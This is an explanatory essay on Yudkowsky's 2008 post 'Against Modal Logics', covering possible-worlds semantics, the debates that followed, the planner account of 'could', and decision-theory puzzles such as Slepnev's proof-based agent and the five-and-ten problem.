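# Yudkowsky's "Against Modal Logics" (2008) and the reduction of concepts to algorithms

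## What the post argues, and what modal logic is

"Against Modal Logics" is a short essay that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, published on 27 August 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky was trying to work out how to build an AI with safe goals, and philosophers kept telling him to read philosophy. He answers that most philosophy, including modern analytic philosophy, is useless for that job because philosophers do not insist on reduction, which means explaining a notion in terms that do not already contain it. For a notion such as possibility, Yudkowsky wants the algorithm that produces it in a mind. His main example of what philosophers produce instead is modal logic, the logic of "necessarily" and "possibly".

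The essay contains no formulas and no explanation of what a modal logic is, so some of the logic has to come first.

### Modal logic in outline

Ordinary propositional logic has letters for statements and signs for "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→). Modal logic adds the operators □ ("necessarily") and ◇ ("possibly"). Either can be defined using the other, since "possibly p" (◇p) means "it is not necessary that not-p" (¬□¬p). Knowing whether p is true is enough to evaluate ¬p, but not □p. For example, "seven is odd" and "Paris is the capital of France" are both true, but only the first seems necessary.

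The standard solution, which the logician Saul Kripke worked out around 1960, is the possible-worlds model, or Kripke model. It has three parts: a set of points called worlds, a relation that fixes which worlds are accessible from each world, and a record of which basic statements are true at each world. Then □p is true at a world if p is true at every world accessible from it, and ◇p is true at a world if p is true at at least one world accessible from it.

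Suppose there are three worlds, w1, w2 and w3. Only w2 is accessible from w1, only w3 is accessible from w2, and no world is accessible from w3. The proposition p is true only at w2. Then the formula □p → □□p ("if p is necessary, then it is necessary that p is necessary") is false at w1. □p is true at w1 because p is true at w2, the only accessible world. But p is false at w3, so □p is false at w2, which makes □□p false at w1. The simpler formula □p → p is also false at w1, since □p is true there and p is false. At w3, every □ statement is true because there is no accessible world where it could fail, and every ◇ statement is false because there is no accessible world where it could hold.

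Both failures come from arrows that the model lacks. Suppose that every world sees itself, which makes the relation reflexive. Then □p cannot be true at a world where p is false, because that world is among the ones to check, and □p → p holds everywhere. Suppose also that whenever u sees v and v sees x, u sees x, which makes the relation transitive. Any world two steps away from u is then also one step away, so if □p is true at u, p is true two steps out as well, and □p → □□p holds everywhere. The logic of all models that meet both conditions has the name S4. Other conditions give other logics:

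| Condition on "sees" | Formula that now holds at every world | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| none | □(p → q) → (□p → □q) | K |
| reflexive | also □p → p | T |
| reflexive and transitive | also □p → □□p | S4 |
| reflexive, transitive and symmetric (if u sees v, v sees u) | also p → □◇p | S5 |

The right conditions depend on what □ means. If it means "someone knows that", □p → p is reasonable, since nobody can know a falsehood. If it means "it is obligatory that", as in deontic logic, the same formula is absurd, since people do not always do what they ought to. Logicians use a different logic when □ means "there is a proof that", and Yudkowsky's own research institute later used that logic. These different meanings are why there are many modal logics, the "proliferation" Yudkowsky complains about.

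The definition doesn't specify what a world is. The example needed only three numbers and two arrows, and a few lines of code could check any formula in it. The definition also doesn't specify where the arrows go. Someone who wants ◇ to mean "possibly" must decide which worlds are possible from which, and has only their own sense of possibility to go by.

### The argument

Yudkowsky calls a failed reduction a "bounce". In his example, someone tries to analyse the word "could" and defines it as the set of realizable worlds A′ that follows from a starting world A under a set of physical laws f. "Realizable" is another word for "possible", so the definition keeps the puzzling notion as a basic term, even though the symbols make it look like progress. He calls this "the illusion of formality".

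Removing the suspect word from the definition does not help. If the laws are deterministic and A is the complete present state of the actual world, only one future follows from A, and anything that does not happen was impossible. That is not what people mean when they say they could have taken the other road. If A may vary, someone has to decide which starting worlds to allow, which was the original question. The rule for ◇ in a Kripke model has the same problem. It explains ◇p in terms of the worlds accessible from a given world, and when ◇ stands for possibility, "accessible" can only mean "counts as possible from here".

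Yudkowsky uses an analogy from programming to explain why careful people stop there. A function call is a line of code that runs another routine by name, so a programmer who reads the line sees the name but not how the routine works. Similarly, when a philosopher judges that something is possible, their brain has run some procedure, but they can introspect only on the result. A primitive symbol for "possible" then marks where the procedure ran without showing how it works. The logic built on that symbol may be exact, but the procedure is still unknown.

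He had described what he wanted in its place some months earlier, in *Dissolving the Question* (2008). His example is the old argument over whether a tree that falls unheard makes a sound. Yudkowsky thinks it isn't enough to show that both sides expect exactly the same observations and declare the argument empty, because that doesn't explain why people still feel there is a question. He explains the feeling with a sketch of a neural network in which a central unit, representing the category, can remain undecided after every unit for an observable feature has its value. As an exercise, he then asks the reader to write out the steps by which a mind arrives at the intuitions behind the free will debate. Neither a refutation of free will nor an account of why evolution favoured the belief would count.

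Yudkowsky then turns to building an AI. An AI consists of electrons in the one actual world, and he writes, "I can't order a possible transistor." If the AI ever reasons about possibility, it will be because attaching the label "possible" at certain points in a computation helps it predict and steer the real world. Its builder therefore has to know where the label is attached, by what rule, and what regularity makes it useful. *Possibility and Could-ness*, from June 2008, proposes that "could" is a label that a planning program puts on states it has found a way to reach.

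He then turns to the profession as a whole, writing that "Philosophy doesn't resolve things, it compiles positions and arguments." Someone building an AI, by contrast, must choose an answer, implement it and find out whether it was right, and he warns that a wrong answer could be fatal. As an example, he says the debate about zombies, hypothetical beings physically identical to humans but without consciousness, should have ended long ago. He thinks a field that still debates them is unlikely to build anything complicated on the answer.

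This complaint is independent of the argument about possibility. ◇ might well leave possibility unexplained even if philosophers agreed quickly, and a slow, quarrelsome discipline might still contain the right account of possibility somewhere. The complaint also has much weaker evidence behind it, since Yudkowsky writes that he looks at philosophy "every now and then", mainly to explain things to philosophers.

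Yudkowsky names some work that meets his standard. The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave causality a mathematical structure that is more than a new way to say "because". The physicist Julian Barbour tried to explain time in terms of things that are not temporal. Yudkowsky also thinks Bayesianism, which treats degrees of belief as probabilities and revises them by a fixed rule, shows that quantitative uncertainty has a single correct structure. Among philosophical books he picks out *Good and Real* by Gary Drescher, an AI researcher turned philosopher, though he had stopped reading in the first chapter to write up his own ideas before Drescher's phrasing could influence them. He also mentions Derek Parfit and Daniel Dennett, and admits he has read little of Dennett. The list is uneven, and one commenter objected that nobody has established Barbour's reduction the way physicists established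 that heat is molecular motion, pointing to published criticism by the physicist Fay Dowker.

Yudkowsky told a commenter that he had never called good philosophy impossible. He was objecting that the field had not organised its good work well enough to be worth searching. The essay also does not dispute any theorem of modal logic, and the three-world calculation above is correct whether or not one accepts his argument.

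### Its place in the Sequences

The essay is part of the Sequences, a series of linked posts that Yudkowsky wrote between 2006 and 2009, now on LessWrong. He labelled it a continuation of "Grasping Slippery Things", a June 2008 post about how attempted reductions go wrong, and remarked that he had already said most of what he meant to say in that earlier post. He also listed it as a follow-up to "Possibility and Could-ness" and to "Three Fallacies of Teleology", which was published two days earlier and warns against treating a thing's purpose as a property of the thing.

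The most closely related post is *Dreams of AI Design*, published about eighteen hours earlier, which contains the premise the essay needs: "Artificial Intelligence is fundamentally about reducing the mental to the non-mental." Yudkowsky argues there that people who have lived inside a mind for decades think they know how one works, although nearly all of its workings are hidden from them. In "Against Modal Logics" he accuses philosophers of the same mistake. Both posts came at the end of a summer he had spent mostly on metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what could make them true, and his impatience with philosophers who felt ignored on that subject shows. The one-line summary of the essay in LessWrong Wiki's *Less Wrong/2008 Articles/Summaries* covers only the claim that very little philosophy helps with AI research, and omits possibility and the bounce.

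### The replies of 2008

The commenter Tyrrell McAllister agreed that modal logic is an exact arrangement of black boxes but rejected the explanation for it. He wrote that philosophers know somebody ought to fill the boxes, but cannot agree on what goes in them or even on what would count as filling one. Meanwhile, he argued, they can offer a common vocabulary for comparing candidates. He suspected that only a working AI could win such an argument, and told Yudkowsky that he was disregarding the tradition about the right amount. Another commenter replied that without an agreed test for a full box, philosophers would go on juggling boxes forever.

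McAllister's reply bears on the argument because it contradicts the claim that modern philosophy does not even strive for reduction. It also raises a difficulty for Yudkowsky. His test in *Dissolving the Question* is that one can walk through the algorithm step by step and no feeling of a question remains, but he warns in the same post that people may believe they have finished when they have not. Two people who disagree about whether a reduction is complete can hardly settle it by comparing feelings, and the obvious alternative is a program that does the job.

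Another commenter thought that Kripke had already removed the mystery by treating possible worlds as "simply states of information". Good for Kripke, Yudkowsky answered, but the phrase does not solve an AI problem. He asked in what form a mind represents other worlds when only one is real, and whether any possible world contains zombies. If philosophers cannot agree about the zombies, then "state of information" does little to settle which worlds to include. This is a good answer, and it applies the bounce argument to a new synonym. The two men's views were closer than they sound, though, because Yudkowsky also locates possibility in the mind's information about the world and only found the mechanism missing.

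Some of the sharpest objections came from commenters whom Yudkowsky did not answer in the thread. One asked why the large number of modal logics should count against philosophers. Logicians developed them as formal systems with different axioms, much as geometers developed non-Euclidean geometries, and nobody holds the variety of geometries against geometry. The same commenter added that most philosophers, except David Lewis and his few followers, treat possible worlds as a convenient way of talking. These points show that the "proliferation" of modal logics is not evidence against philosophers, and they remove most of the force of Yudkowsky's question whether anyone has ever seen a possible world, but they do not address his request for an algorithm.

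A philosophy student compared modal logic with probability theory. Modal logic determines what follows once some sentences have been marked possible, but not which sentences to mark. Similarly, the axioms of probability determine that if a die lands on each face with probability 1/6, an even number has probability 1/2, but they don't determine the 1/6. So if modal logic is a bounce, the Bayesianism that Yudkowsky holds up as a model seems to be one too. The parallel is incomplete, because Bayes' rule specifies how a machine should change its probabilities when evidence comes in, while the rules for □ give no comparable instruction for redrawing the arrows. Still, the starting probabilities have to be supplied from outside the formalism, just as the arrows do. On this view, the fault lies in how modal logic is used. It is a bounce when someone presents it as the explanation of possibility,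 and otherwise it is a tool that needs an input.

In another exchange, a critic found the essay confused because whatever is actual is trivially possible. A defender replied that Yudkowsky had not denied this but was arguing that neither unrealised possibilities nor impossibilities exist, so nothing that physically exists distinguishes them. The response was that the laws of nature do distinguish them, which raised the question of whether one can dismiss real possibilities while keeping real laws. The essay does not address this objection. It treats possibility throughout as something that a mind attaches to its picture of the world.

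Robin Hanson commented that the standard response to such complaints is "If you think you can do better ...". By "better" he meant a tradition that could sustain itself, not just a single good result. Yudkowsky replied that he was mainly addressing philosophers who asked why he ignored their work on metaethics. He said some of them might have done what he needed, but that didn't help him if he had to wade through all of philosophy to find it. He added that if he did want to found a tradition, his blog posts would make up a large part of it, and he would put more effort into formalising them and publishing in journals. Hanson's challenge concerns Yudkowsky's standing to complain, and the quality of the bounce argument doesn't depend on whether he founds a tradition. The same goes for the commenter who called Yudkowsky a "seventh rate thinker" and dared him to publish in a leading philosophy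 journal.

### The 2011 debate over naturalism

Yudkowsky wrote in the essay that if there was a central repository of "reductionist-grade naturalistic cognitive philosophy", he had never heard of it. Luke Muehlhauser, then a prolific LessWrong author, quoted the line in *Less Wrong Rationality and Mainstream Philosophy* (2011) and replied that hundreds of philosophers do exactly this kind of philosophy. He traced their approach to W. V. Quine, the Harvard philosopher who in the 1960s described the theory of knowledge as a chapter of psychology. Quine held that philosophy is continuous with science, and he preferred to dissolve or recast the traditional big questions rather than answer them directly. Muehlhauser conceded that most philosophers still work without regard to cognitive science, and he advised readers to study statistics, AI and cognitive science before any Quinean philosophy.

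Yudkowsky doubted that the resemblance went deep and proposed a "litmus test", which was to ask for the Quinean position on free will. He expected naturalists to call the notion nonsense. He wanted an answer that named particular algorithms and showed how a brain running them without knowing it would come to have people's intuitions about free will. He thought denying libertarian free will, the kind that escapes prior causes, was as elementary as grade-school arithmetic, and he had no interest in a school of thought merely for getting it right. He asked Muehlhauser to name one philosophical question that these philosophers had turned into an algorithm and to sketch the algorithm.

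Muehlhauser replied with a list of about twenty contributions. Several were studies of the mental processes behind philosophical intuitions, such as Joshua Greene's brain-scanning work on moral judgment. Yudkowsky answered that, in general, identifying a bias that inclines philosophers towards a view does not go as far as breaking the view down into its mechanism. He granted that philosophers had done interesting work on a few problems, but credited several other entries to other fields because Alfred Tarski was a mathematician and Pearl an AI researcher.

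The strongest entry was Dennett's *Freedom Evolves*, which Muehlhauser described as a whole book on how evolution produced the algorithms behind the experience of free will. On that description, it passes the litmus test, or at least addresses the right question. Yudkowsky had already named Dennett as an exception. But Dennett was Quine's student, and according to Muehlhauser, Drescher wrote *Good and Real* after studying under Dennett. So two of the few authors whom the 2008 essay exempts come from the tradition whose existence was in dispute.

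Muehlhauser also remarked that Yudkowsky's account of free will, as he remembered it, cited none of the relevant science, while the philosophers on his list did. This exposes an ambiguity in the essay. Yudkowsky calls his work cognitive science, which requires evidence that human brains run the proposed algorithm, whereas someone building an AI needs only an algorithm that works. The essay's litmus test requires an account in the form of an algorithm but doesn't specify which standard the account must meet.

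Yudkowsky allowed that philosophers can be useful and that their vocabulary sometimes helps, but maintained that he had invented his positions as he needed them and looked up the nearest philosophical equivalents afterwards, because some ideas are easier to reinvent than to find and modify. Muehlhauser said he was satisfied. Their exchange was almost entirely about the state of philosophy as a profession, but Muehlhauser's list included one modal logic, deontic logic, which he thought might help to constrain partly autonomous machines such as battlefield robots. Yudkowsky answered that it was useless for AI and that any competent researcher would see this at once, and he supported his answer with a link.

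## Possibility: "could" as a label in a planning algorithm

Yudkowsky had published his own account of possibility, *Possibility and Could-ness*, about ten weeks before "Against Modal Logics". He begins by asking the reader to explain "could" without "can", "possible", "able", "choose" or any other synonym. Everyone knows what it takes for there to be three apples on a table, and how to check. But Yudkowsky finds no arrangement of particles that would distinguish a table with three apples where there could have been four from one where there could not. He concludes that possibility belongs to a mind's map of the world, then describes a procedure that could put it there.

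### The planner and its labels

Some of the earliest AI programs were simple planners. A programmer supplies a start state, a goal state and a table showing which state results from taking a given action in a given state. The program searches for a series of actions that leads from the start to the goal. In one method, forward chaining, the program keeps a growing collection of states it has found a way to reach and labels each one "reachable from START". Once the goal has this label, the program has a plan.

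Suppose there are five states, START, A, B, C and GOAL, and the table contains only three moves: from START to A, from START to B, and from A to GOAL. No move leads to C.

| Round | Moves the program follows | States labelled "reachable" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | START |
| 1 | START to A, START to B | START, A, B |
| 2 | A to GOAL | START, A, B, GOAL |

After round 2, the program traces the path back from GOAL through A to START and outputs "go to A". Further rounds would add no labels, so C would stay unlabelled.

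The program is deterministic, so with this table and this goal it always outputs "go to A", but B still has its label. "It could have gone to B" is true because B is in the labelled set, and "it was always going to A" is true because of how the program chooses from that set. The two statements describe different parts of one computation. A programmer couldn't save effort by leaving B unlabelled and having the program output the only action it will ever output, because the program has to search to determine which action that is.

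Yudkowsky proposes that human brains instinctively run a planner of this general kind, and that the feeling that you could go to San Francisco any time you wanted is what the label "reachable" feels like from inside. The planner labels basic actions as reachable at the outset, because the search needs somewhere to start, and then extends the label to whatever those actions would lead to. For example, if you can throw a rock, and a thrown rock would break the window, then you can break the window.

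Yudkowsky explains "couldn't" similarly. In one of his examples, a player must cover at least one of several boards, each with 24 open cells, using 12 dominoes. If the cells are coloured so that every domino must cover one grey and one yellow cell, the player can rule out any board with unequal numbers of the two colours without trying arrangements one at a time. Yudkowsky suggests that the mind has a second label for states it has ruled out in this way. On his account, people who hear that the world is deterministic attach this label to every action except one, even though those actions are already labelled "reachable", and the conflict between the two labels is much of what makes free will puzzling.

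This account explains "could" without having to specify which worlds are "realizable". The planner starts from a single state, the actual one, and takes its alternatives from a list of actions stored in the program. Anyone can read that list without first knowing what is possible.

The planning account covers only part of what people mean by "possible". Yudkowsky distinguishes "I could have a heart attack at any time" from "I could have a heart attack any time I wanted to". The first assigns some probability to an event and has nothing to do with plans. He says less about the necessity of "seven is odd", which involves neither an agent nor a goal.

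### What S4 describes and what it leaves out

"Reachable in zero or more steps" is a relation between states, so it gives a possible-worlds model in which the states are the worlds. The relation is reflexive because every state reaches itself in zero steps. It is transitive because a path from START to A and a path from A to GOAL join into a path from START to GOAL. Every theorem of S4 holds when the relation has these two properties, so S4 holds in the example and on any other map of this kind. The stronger logic S5 would be wrong here because it also requires the relation to be symmetric, and no path leads from A back to START.

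So the logic is correct, and it is useful to a programmer. If A is reachable from START and GOAL is reachable from A, there is no need to search again from START. But S4 would describe a different table of moves equally well, and it doesn't explain where the arrows come from or why a program should compute them. In the planner, the arrows come from the table of actions, and the program follows them because this lets it compare routes without travelling them. Yudkowsky asks for both of these explanations in his essay.

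The fit with S4 also depends on each action having a single known result. The philosopher Anthony Kenny objected in 1975 that ability in general does not obey the laws of modal logic, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes his example. Someone with a face-down pack of cards can, on request, pick a card that is either red or black, but they cannot pick a red card on request, or a black card on request. In every possible-worlds model, however, if "p or q" is possible, then p is possible or q is possible. Switching from S4 to a weaker logic doesn't help, because this principle already holds in K, the weakest of the standard systems.

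A planner can handle the case with a small change. Its table lists a set of results for the action "draw a card", and the program labels a set of states reachable only if some action is sure to end inside it. The program then labels "red or black" reachable, but not "red" or "black" alone. Logicians have made a corresponding repair by relating each world to sets of worlds instead of single worlds. Here we can tell which logic to use from how the algorithm works.

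### "If I wanted"

Yudkowsky advises replacing "I could achieve X" with the fuller statement that I could reach X by taking some action, if I wanted. G. E. Moore had already argued in 1912 that "I could have done otherwise" is short for "I would have, if I had chosen", and David Hume had said something similar in the eighteenth century. Philosophers call this the conditional analysis of ability. In its usual modern form, a person is able to do something exactly when they would do it if they tried.

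The standard counterexample, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes from a 1968 paper by Keith Lehrer, concerns a bowl of red sweets and a man with a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. It is true that if he chose to take one, he would. But he is incapable of choosing to, so most people would say that he can't take one.

The planner's result for this man depends on how his aversion enters the algorithm. If the aversion keeps "take a red sweet" off the list of actions, the action never gets the label "could", which matches the ordinary verdict that he can't take one. If the action is on the list and the aversion only gives it a terrible score, the action keeps the label, and by Yudkowsky's definition the man could take a red sweet. Yudkowsky accepts a similar result for a man who would never want to kill himself. That man could jump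 off a cliff, even though it is impossible that he will hit the ground. This seems tolerable for someone with no wish to die but much less so for someone with a phobia, although the planner may process the two cases in the same way. Turning a dispute about the word "can" into a question about how a particular mind works is an improvement, but the algorithm's answer doesn't always match the one people give.

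One could reply that Yudkowsky was explaining a feeling and didn't need to define a word, but he also offers a definition when he calls the planner's supposition about its own output the "proper cashing-out of *could*". The reply works better against a second counterexample. In *Free Will and Modal Responsibility*, Knowles (2025) describes someone who doesn't want to go for a walk because of hypnosis or a neural implant. They would still go if they wanted to, but they are not free to go. The planner account predicts that this person will feel free, which seems right, but it doesn't explain why everyone else, knowing about the implant, disagrees.

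Knowles prefers to ask what is possible given the external facts alone, leaving the person's desires and values unspecified. This is because "anyone would have done the same in those circumstances" is a good excuse only if the circumstances exclude the speaker's own character, while "anyone exactly like me would have done the same" is no excuse. A planner leaves a similar gap when it holds its map fixed and varies its own action. But Knowles insists that the gap must not come from ignorance, because freedom that vanished once people knew more would not be worth much. For Yudkowsky the gap is a kind of ignorance, because a program cannot know its decision until it has finished deciding. Yudkowsky's best defence is that more knowledge would not remove this ignorance, since any procedure for choosing between actions has to run before it has a result.

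The planner supplies a criterion for which actions are available, which recent conditional analyses lack. In 2017 Matthew Mandelkern and colleagues proposed that a person can do something if they would succeed by trying some "practically available" action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts their theory incomplete because they did not explain what makes an action practically available. In a planner, an available action is an entry on the list. Which actions are on a person's list is then a question for psychology, and Yudkowsky's post offers no evidence about it.

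Despite Lehrer's example, Mandelkern (2024) uses judgments about probability to defend some version of the conditional approach in *Chance, Ability, and Control*, while conceding that its simplest form has serious problems. Suppose a small child hits the bullseye about once in a thousand throws. If people are asked for the chance that she will be able to hit it on her next throw, they naturally answer 0.1 percent, which is the chance that she hits it if she tries.

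### Supposing an action one will not take

The planner has to work out what would follow from actions it will never take. Yudkowsky himself describes the algorithm as supposing that its output is A and deriving one result, supposing that its output is B and deriving another, and then picking. All but one of these suppositions are false, so the planner is relying on counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened if something had been otherwise. A critic can fairly ask whether the account explains "could" using a "would" that it leaves unexplained.

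The five-state planner can suppose that it goes to B without contradiction, because it only reads a row of its table, and the map contains no planner whose behaviour would have to change. However, the row may be inaccurate. If the table lists a road to B that is closed, the program will still produce the label, and presumably the feeling, but it could not have gone there. Calling the row accurate means that the program would have arrived at B if it had set out. Philosophers find such statements awkward if the world is deterministic. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, points out that on standard theories, had you chosen differently, either the laws of nature would have been broken or the initial conditions of the universe would have been different, and neither seems right.

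The difficulty becomes practical when the program is part of the world it reasons about. Vladimir Slepnev, a contributor to LessWrong, took up this case in 2010 in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*. He imagines two deterministic programs. The first, world(), calls the second, agent(), while computing a payoff. The agent has the complete source code of both, so nothing is uncertain, and its task is to maximize the payoff.

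Slepnev's agent searches for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form "agent() = a implies world() = u". It then returns the action with the highest proven payoff. He tries it on Newcomb's problem, in which a player can take either a closed box alone or both that box and a second one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it expects the player to take that box alone. In the program, the prediction is another call to agent(). The agent finds short proofs that taking both boxes implies a payoff of 1,000 and that taking only the closed box implies 1,000,000, so it takes only the closed box.

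"Implies" here is the ordinary "if … then" of logic, and a statement of that form is true whenever its first part is false. Since the agent does not take both boxes, "if the agent takes both boxes, the payoff is ten million" is true. But the agent cannot prove this statement if its proof system is consistent, because it would act on the proof by taking both boxes, which would make the statement false. The agent cannot complete this argument itself, because the argument assumes that the proof system is consistent, and a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. It therefore never discovers that its other options contradict its own code.

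Slepnev called this a workable concept of "could" and hoped that such results might one day remove the need for theories of counterfactuals "based on modal logics or something". He noted that it works only for an agent's counterfactuals about itself. A commenter suspected that modal logic would be needed again once two agents had to prove things about each other's proofs. Slepnev replied that an ordinary proof checker with strong enough axioms could do that.

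Another commenter saw no mystery, because physical laws already support counterfactuals. The gas law, for example, gives the pressure a gas would have if its temperature doubled. In the same way, the commenter argued, we can take the state of the world at the moment of decision, replace the decider with a version that has chosen differently, and use the laws to work out what follows. The reply was that this method fails when someone plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of themselves. In this game, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate. Replacing only one player leaves the copy's choice fixed, so defecting always looks better, even though two identical programs must choose alike. The player instead needs to know what would happen if the program they share returned a different result. Philosophers and AI researchers call the answer a logical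 counterfactual, because it supposes something logically impossible.

### The five-and-ten problem

Slepnev's argument rules out proofs that make a rejected action look too good, but it gives much less protection against proofs that make one look too bad. One commenter on the post illustrated this with an agent that uses estimated probabilities in place of proofs. Action 1 has a payoff of 1,000 and action 2 has a payoff of 5, but a faulty estimator is nearly certain that action 1 implies a payoff of 1 and that action 2 implies a payoff of 5. The agent therefore takes action 2 and gets 5. Both implications are then true, the first because the agent never took action 1, so a check of the estimator's record would find no mistake.

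The same thing can happen with proofs, and the usual example is the five-and-ten problem. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey from Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a version in code. An agent chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, and its payoff is the value of the bill it takes. It searches for a proof of a pair of statements, one giving the payoff if it takes the $5 and the other the payoff if it takes the $10. It takes the $5 if it proves a pair in which the $5 has the higher payoff, and otherwise it takes the $10.

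Suppose the agent can prove the pair of statements "if I take the 5, I get 5" and "if I take the 10, I get 0". Then it finds the proof and takes the 5. The first statement is true because the agent gets 5, and the second is vacuously true because it doesn't take the 10. A proof of the pair would therefore make the pair true. The agent's proof system can prove that this implication holds, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove the pair itself. Given enough time to search, the agent always takes the 5. More thinking will not help, because it has made no logical mistake.

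Slepnev's own agent would avoid the problem in this simple world, because it collects every proof it can find before choosing, and "if I take the 10, I get 10" has a very short proof. Demski and Garrabrant admit that their agent is slightly rigged, since it treats the two bills differently. They also consider an agent that looks for short proofs first and acts on whatever it finds, and it too takes the 10. But if the world program is harder to analyse, the genuine proof gets longer while the spurious one hardly does, and the problem returns.

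Probabilities do not solve the problem either. If an agent is certain it won't take the 10, it gives that action probability zero, and calculating the expected payoff given that action means dividing zero by zero. Adding a little doubt makes the payoff defined but not necessarily sensible. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It expects going right to be a disaster because it would have to be malfunctioning to do so, and that is its only reason for going left. Forcing the agent to try each action at random now and then gives it real experience to learn from, but the results can mislead. For example, a security guard who steals once, unpredictably, may get away with it, but an interviewer who can read character won't hire a guard who steals as a policy.

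People have no trouble taking the $10, even though imagining taking the $5 may lead them to think something absurd, such as "I'd have to be blind". Demski and Garrabrant consider the reply that counterfactuals are subjective and that each agent invents its own. They answer that this does not dissolve the mystery, because intelligent agents do *something* to reach decisions and nobody has written it down. Yudkowsky asked philosophers for that kind of description in 2008. By that standard, his account of "could" is complete for a planner that is not in its own map, but has a gap when the planner is part of the map.

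Researchers disagree about how serious this gap is. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* thinks the five-and-ten problem comes entirely from using the "if" of logic in place of a counterfactual "if", and that the failure is therefore unsurprising. This is right about the cause, but it leaves open what the counterfactual "if" is. Possible worlds don't obviously provide an answer, because no possible world contains a program that returns something other than what it returns, and the standard possible-worlds theory of counterfactuals makes every statement about what would happen in such a case trivially true. Logicians have been trying to do better for decades, some of them by adding impossible worlds, and *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026) is a recent attempt. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, also on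 LessWrong, suggests avoiding the contradiction by erasing some of what is known about the agent until more than one action is consistent with the rest.

MIRI was hopeful for a time about logical counterfactuals, which Soares and Fallenstein (2015) named in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* as one of two ideas that pointed to promising research. Four years later, Demski and Garrabrant listed them among the open problems. The LessWrong wiki's *5-and-10* page, last edited in March 2026, still presents the puzzle as how to construct a theory of them.

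Some theorists have instead built agents that are uncertain about their own behaviour. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes agents that predict their own actions along with everything else, and treat an action as evidence about the world, including about what similar agents will do. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) analyses a related design, Self-AIXI, which selects each move without knowing its own strategy. An agent that is unsure what it will do never has to divide by zero or suppose something it knows to be impossible. The cosmic-ray example is still a problem for agents that treat their actions as evidence, because an action that an agent almost never takes may be evidence mainly that something has gone wrong with the agent.

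## Programs and causes: formal systems that may escape the charge

Several LessWrong readers who knew some logic thought Yudkowsky had misunderstood the purpose of modal logic. In their view, it is meant to describe how "possible" and "necessary" behave, not to explain either notion. Logicians look for a small set of axioms and work out what follows from them. Explaining where the notions come from is a separate job, although one reader added that any algorithm for possibility will have to satisfy the axioms. Another reader, who did not claim to speak for Yudkowsky, accepted working with an unexplained notion but objected to people stopping there.

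The claim that every algorithm must satisfy the axioms is too strong. In Kenny's example of the pack of cards, a planner whose actions have uncertain results violates a principle of every standard modal logic, so describing it requires a different logic. But the readers' main point, that a description of possibility is not a failed explanation of it, still holds. A table of planetary positions, similarly, describes where the planets are without being a failed theory of gravity.

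### Dynamic logic

One reader, who worked on program analysis, went further and named a modal logic with nothing mysterious in it. Dynamic logic, which dates from the 1970s, has an operator for each program. If a is a program, [a]p means that p holds after every run of a. Let a be this program:

```
x := x + 1
x := 2 * x
```

The sign := means that the machine computes the right-hand side and stores the result under the name on the left. Working backwards from the end of the program shows when [a](x > 5) is true. For x to exceed 5 after the second line, 2x must exceed 5 before it. For that to hold after the first line, 2(x + 1) must exceed 5 before it. So [a](x > 5) is equivalent to 2(x + 1) > 5, an ordinary statement of arithmetic without the operator. For whole numbers, this means that x is at least 2. Starting from 2, the program produces 3 and then 6, which exceeds 5, while starting from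 1 it produces 2 and then 4, which does not.

In the possible-worlds model for this logic, the worlds are states of the machine's memory, and an arrow goes from one state to another if running program a from the first can end in the second. A program that makes random choices may have several arrows leaving one state. If a never halts when started in some state, no arrow leaves that state, and [a]p is true there for every p, just as every □ statement was true at the dead-end world w3. A programmer therefore has to prove separately that the program finishes. Loops make the translation longer because it has to include whole sequences of states, but arithmetic can encode these sequences as numbers.

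Translation into ordinary logic proves little by itself, because it works for any □ that has a possible-worlds model. The translation of □p is "p is true at every world accessible from here". If □ stands for necessity, this leaves "accessible" unexplained. In dynamic logic, the program's instructions determine which states are accessible, and anyone who knows the programming language can work out which states those are.

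The reader concluded from this that one may use any logical operator whose meaning one can define without referring to the operator. Yudkowsky's argument needs a slightly stricter rule, under which the definition must also avoid the notion that the operator stands for. Otherwise, one could define "possible" as "realizable", which is a different word for the same notion.

The same logic, with the same axioms, can pass this test in one use and fail it in another. Computer scientists say that a processor in a network "knows" p if p holds in every state of the network compatible with the contents of that processor's memory. They can check this without any theory of knowledge. But if someone says that a person knows p when p is true at every world compatible with what she knows, the definition is circular.

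Temporal logic, a kind of modal logic, is a standard tool in hardware and software verification, though another reader overstated the case by telling Yudkowsky that the whole field rests on modal logics. Many verification tools use other logics. In temporal logic, □ means "at every later step", and an engineer can use it to state that a chip will eventually answer every request, then have a program check the design. Modal logic also has a practical advantage over predicate logic, the ordinary logic of "for all" and "there is". A program can decide whether any given formula of the basic modal logics is valid, but no program can do this for every formula of predicate logic. Formulas of the basic modal logics can describe only the current world and the worlds reached by following arrows from it.

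### Yudkowsky's 2011 remark

A remark Yudkowsky made on LessWrong in 2011 suggests he would accept much of this. He described a "toxic" view of predicate logic that he had first met in "Good Old-Fashioned AI", the early research tradition whose programs stored knowledge as logical sentences and derived new sentences from them. He had found a different and far more useful view when he studied mathematical logic, including model theory, which concerns the structures that make formal sentences true. He wrote that the philosophers he had attacked in 2008 seemed to think like the early AI researchers rather than the model theorists, and he guessed that the AI researchers had learned their view of logic from philosophers.

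The remark doesn't define the toxic view, and one reader asked Yudkowsky what it was. He may have meant the habit of treating a symbol's name as if it supplied the symbol's meaning. A model theorist can't do this, because in model theory the meaning always comes from a structure that is specified separately. On that reading, Yudkowsky is attacking a way of using symbols that is just as possible in predicate logic, and modal logic is only an example. Kripke's possible-worlds models belong to model theory, so Yudkowsky is unlikely to have meant to reject all of modal logic.

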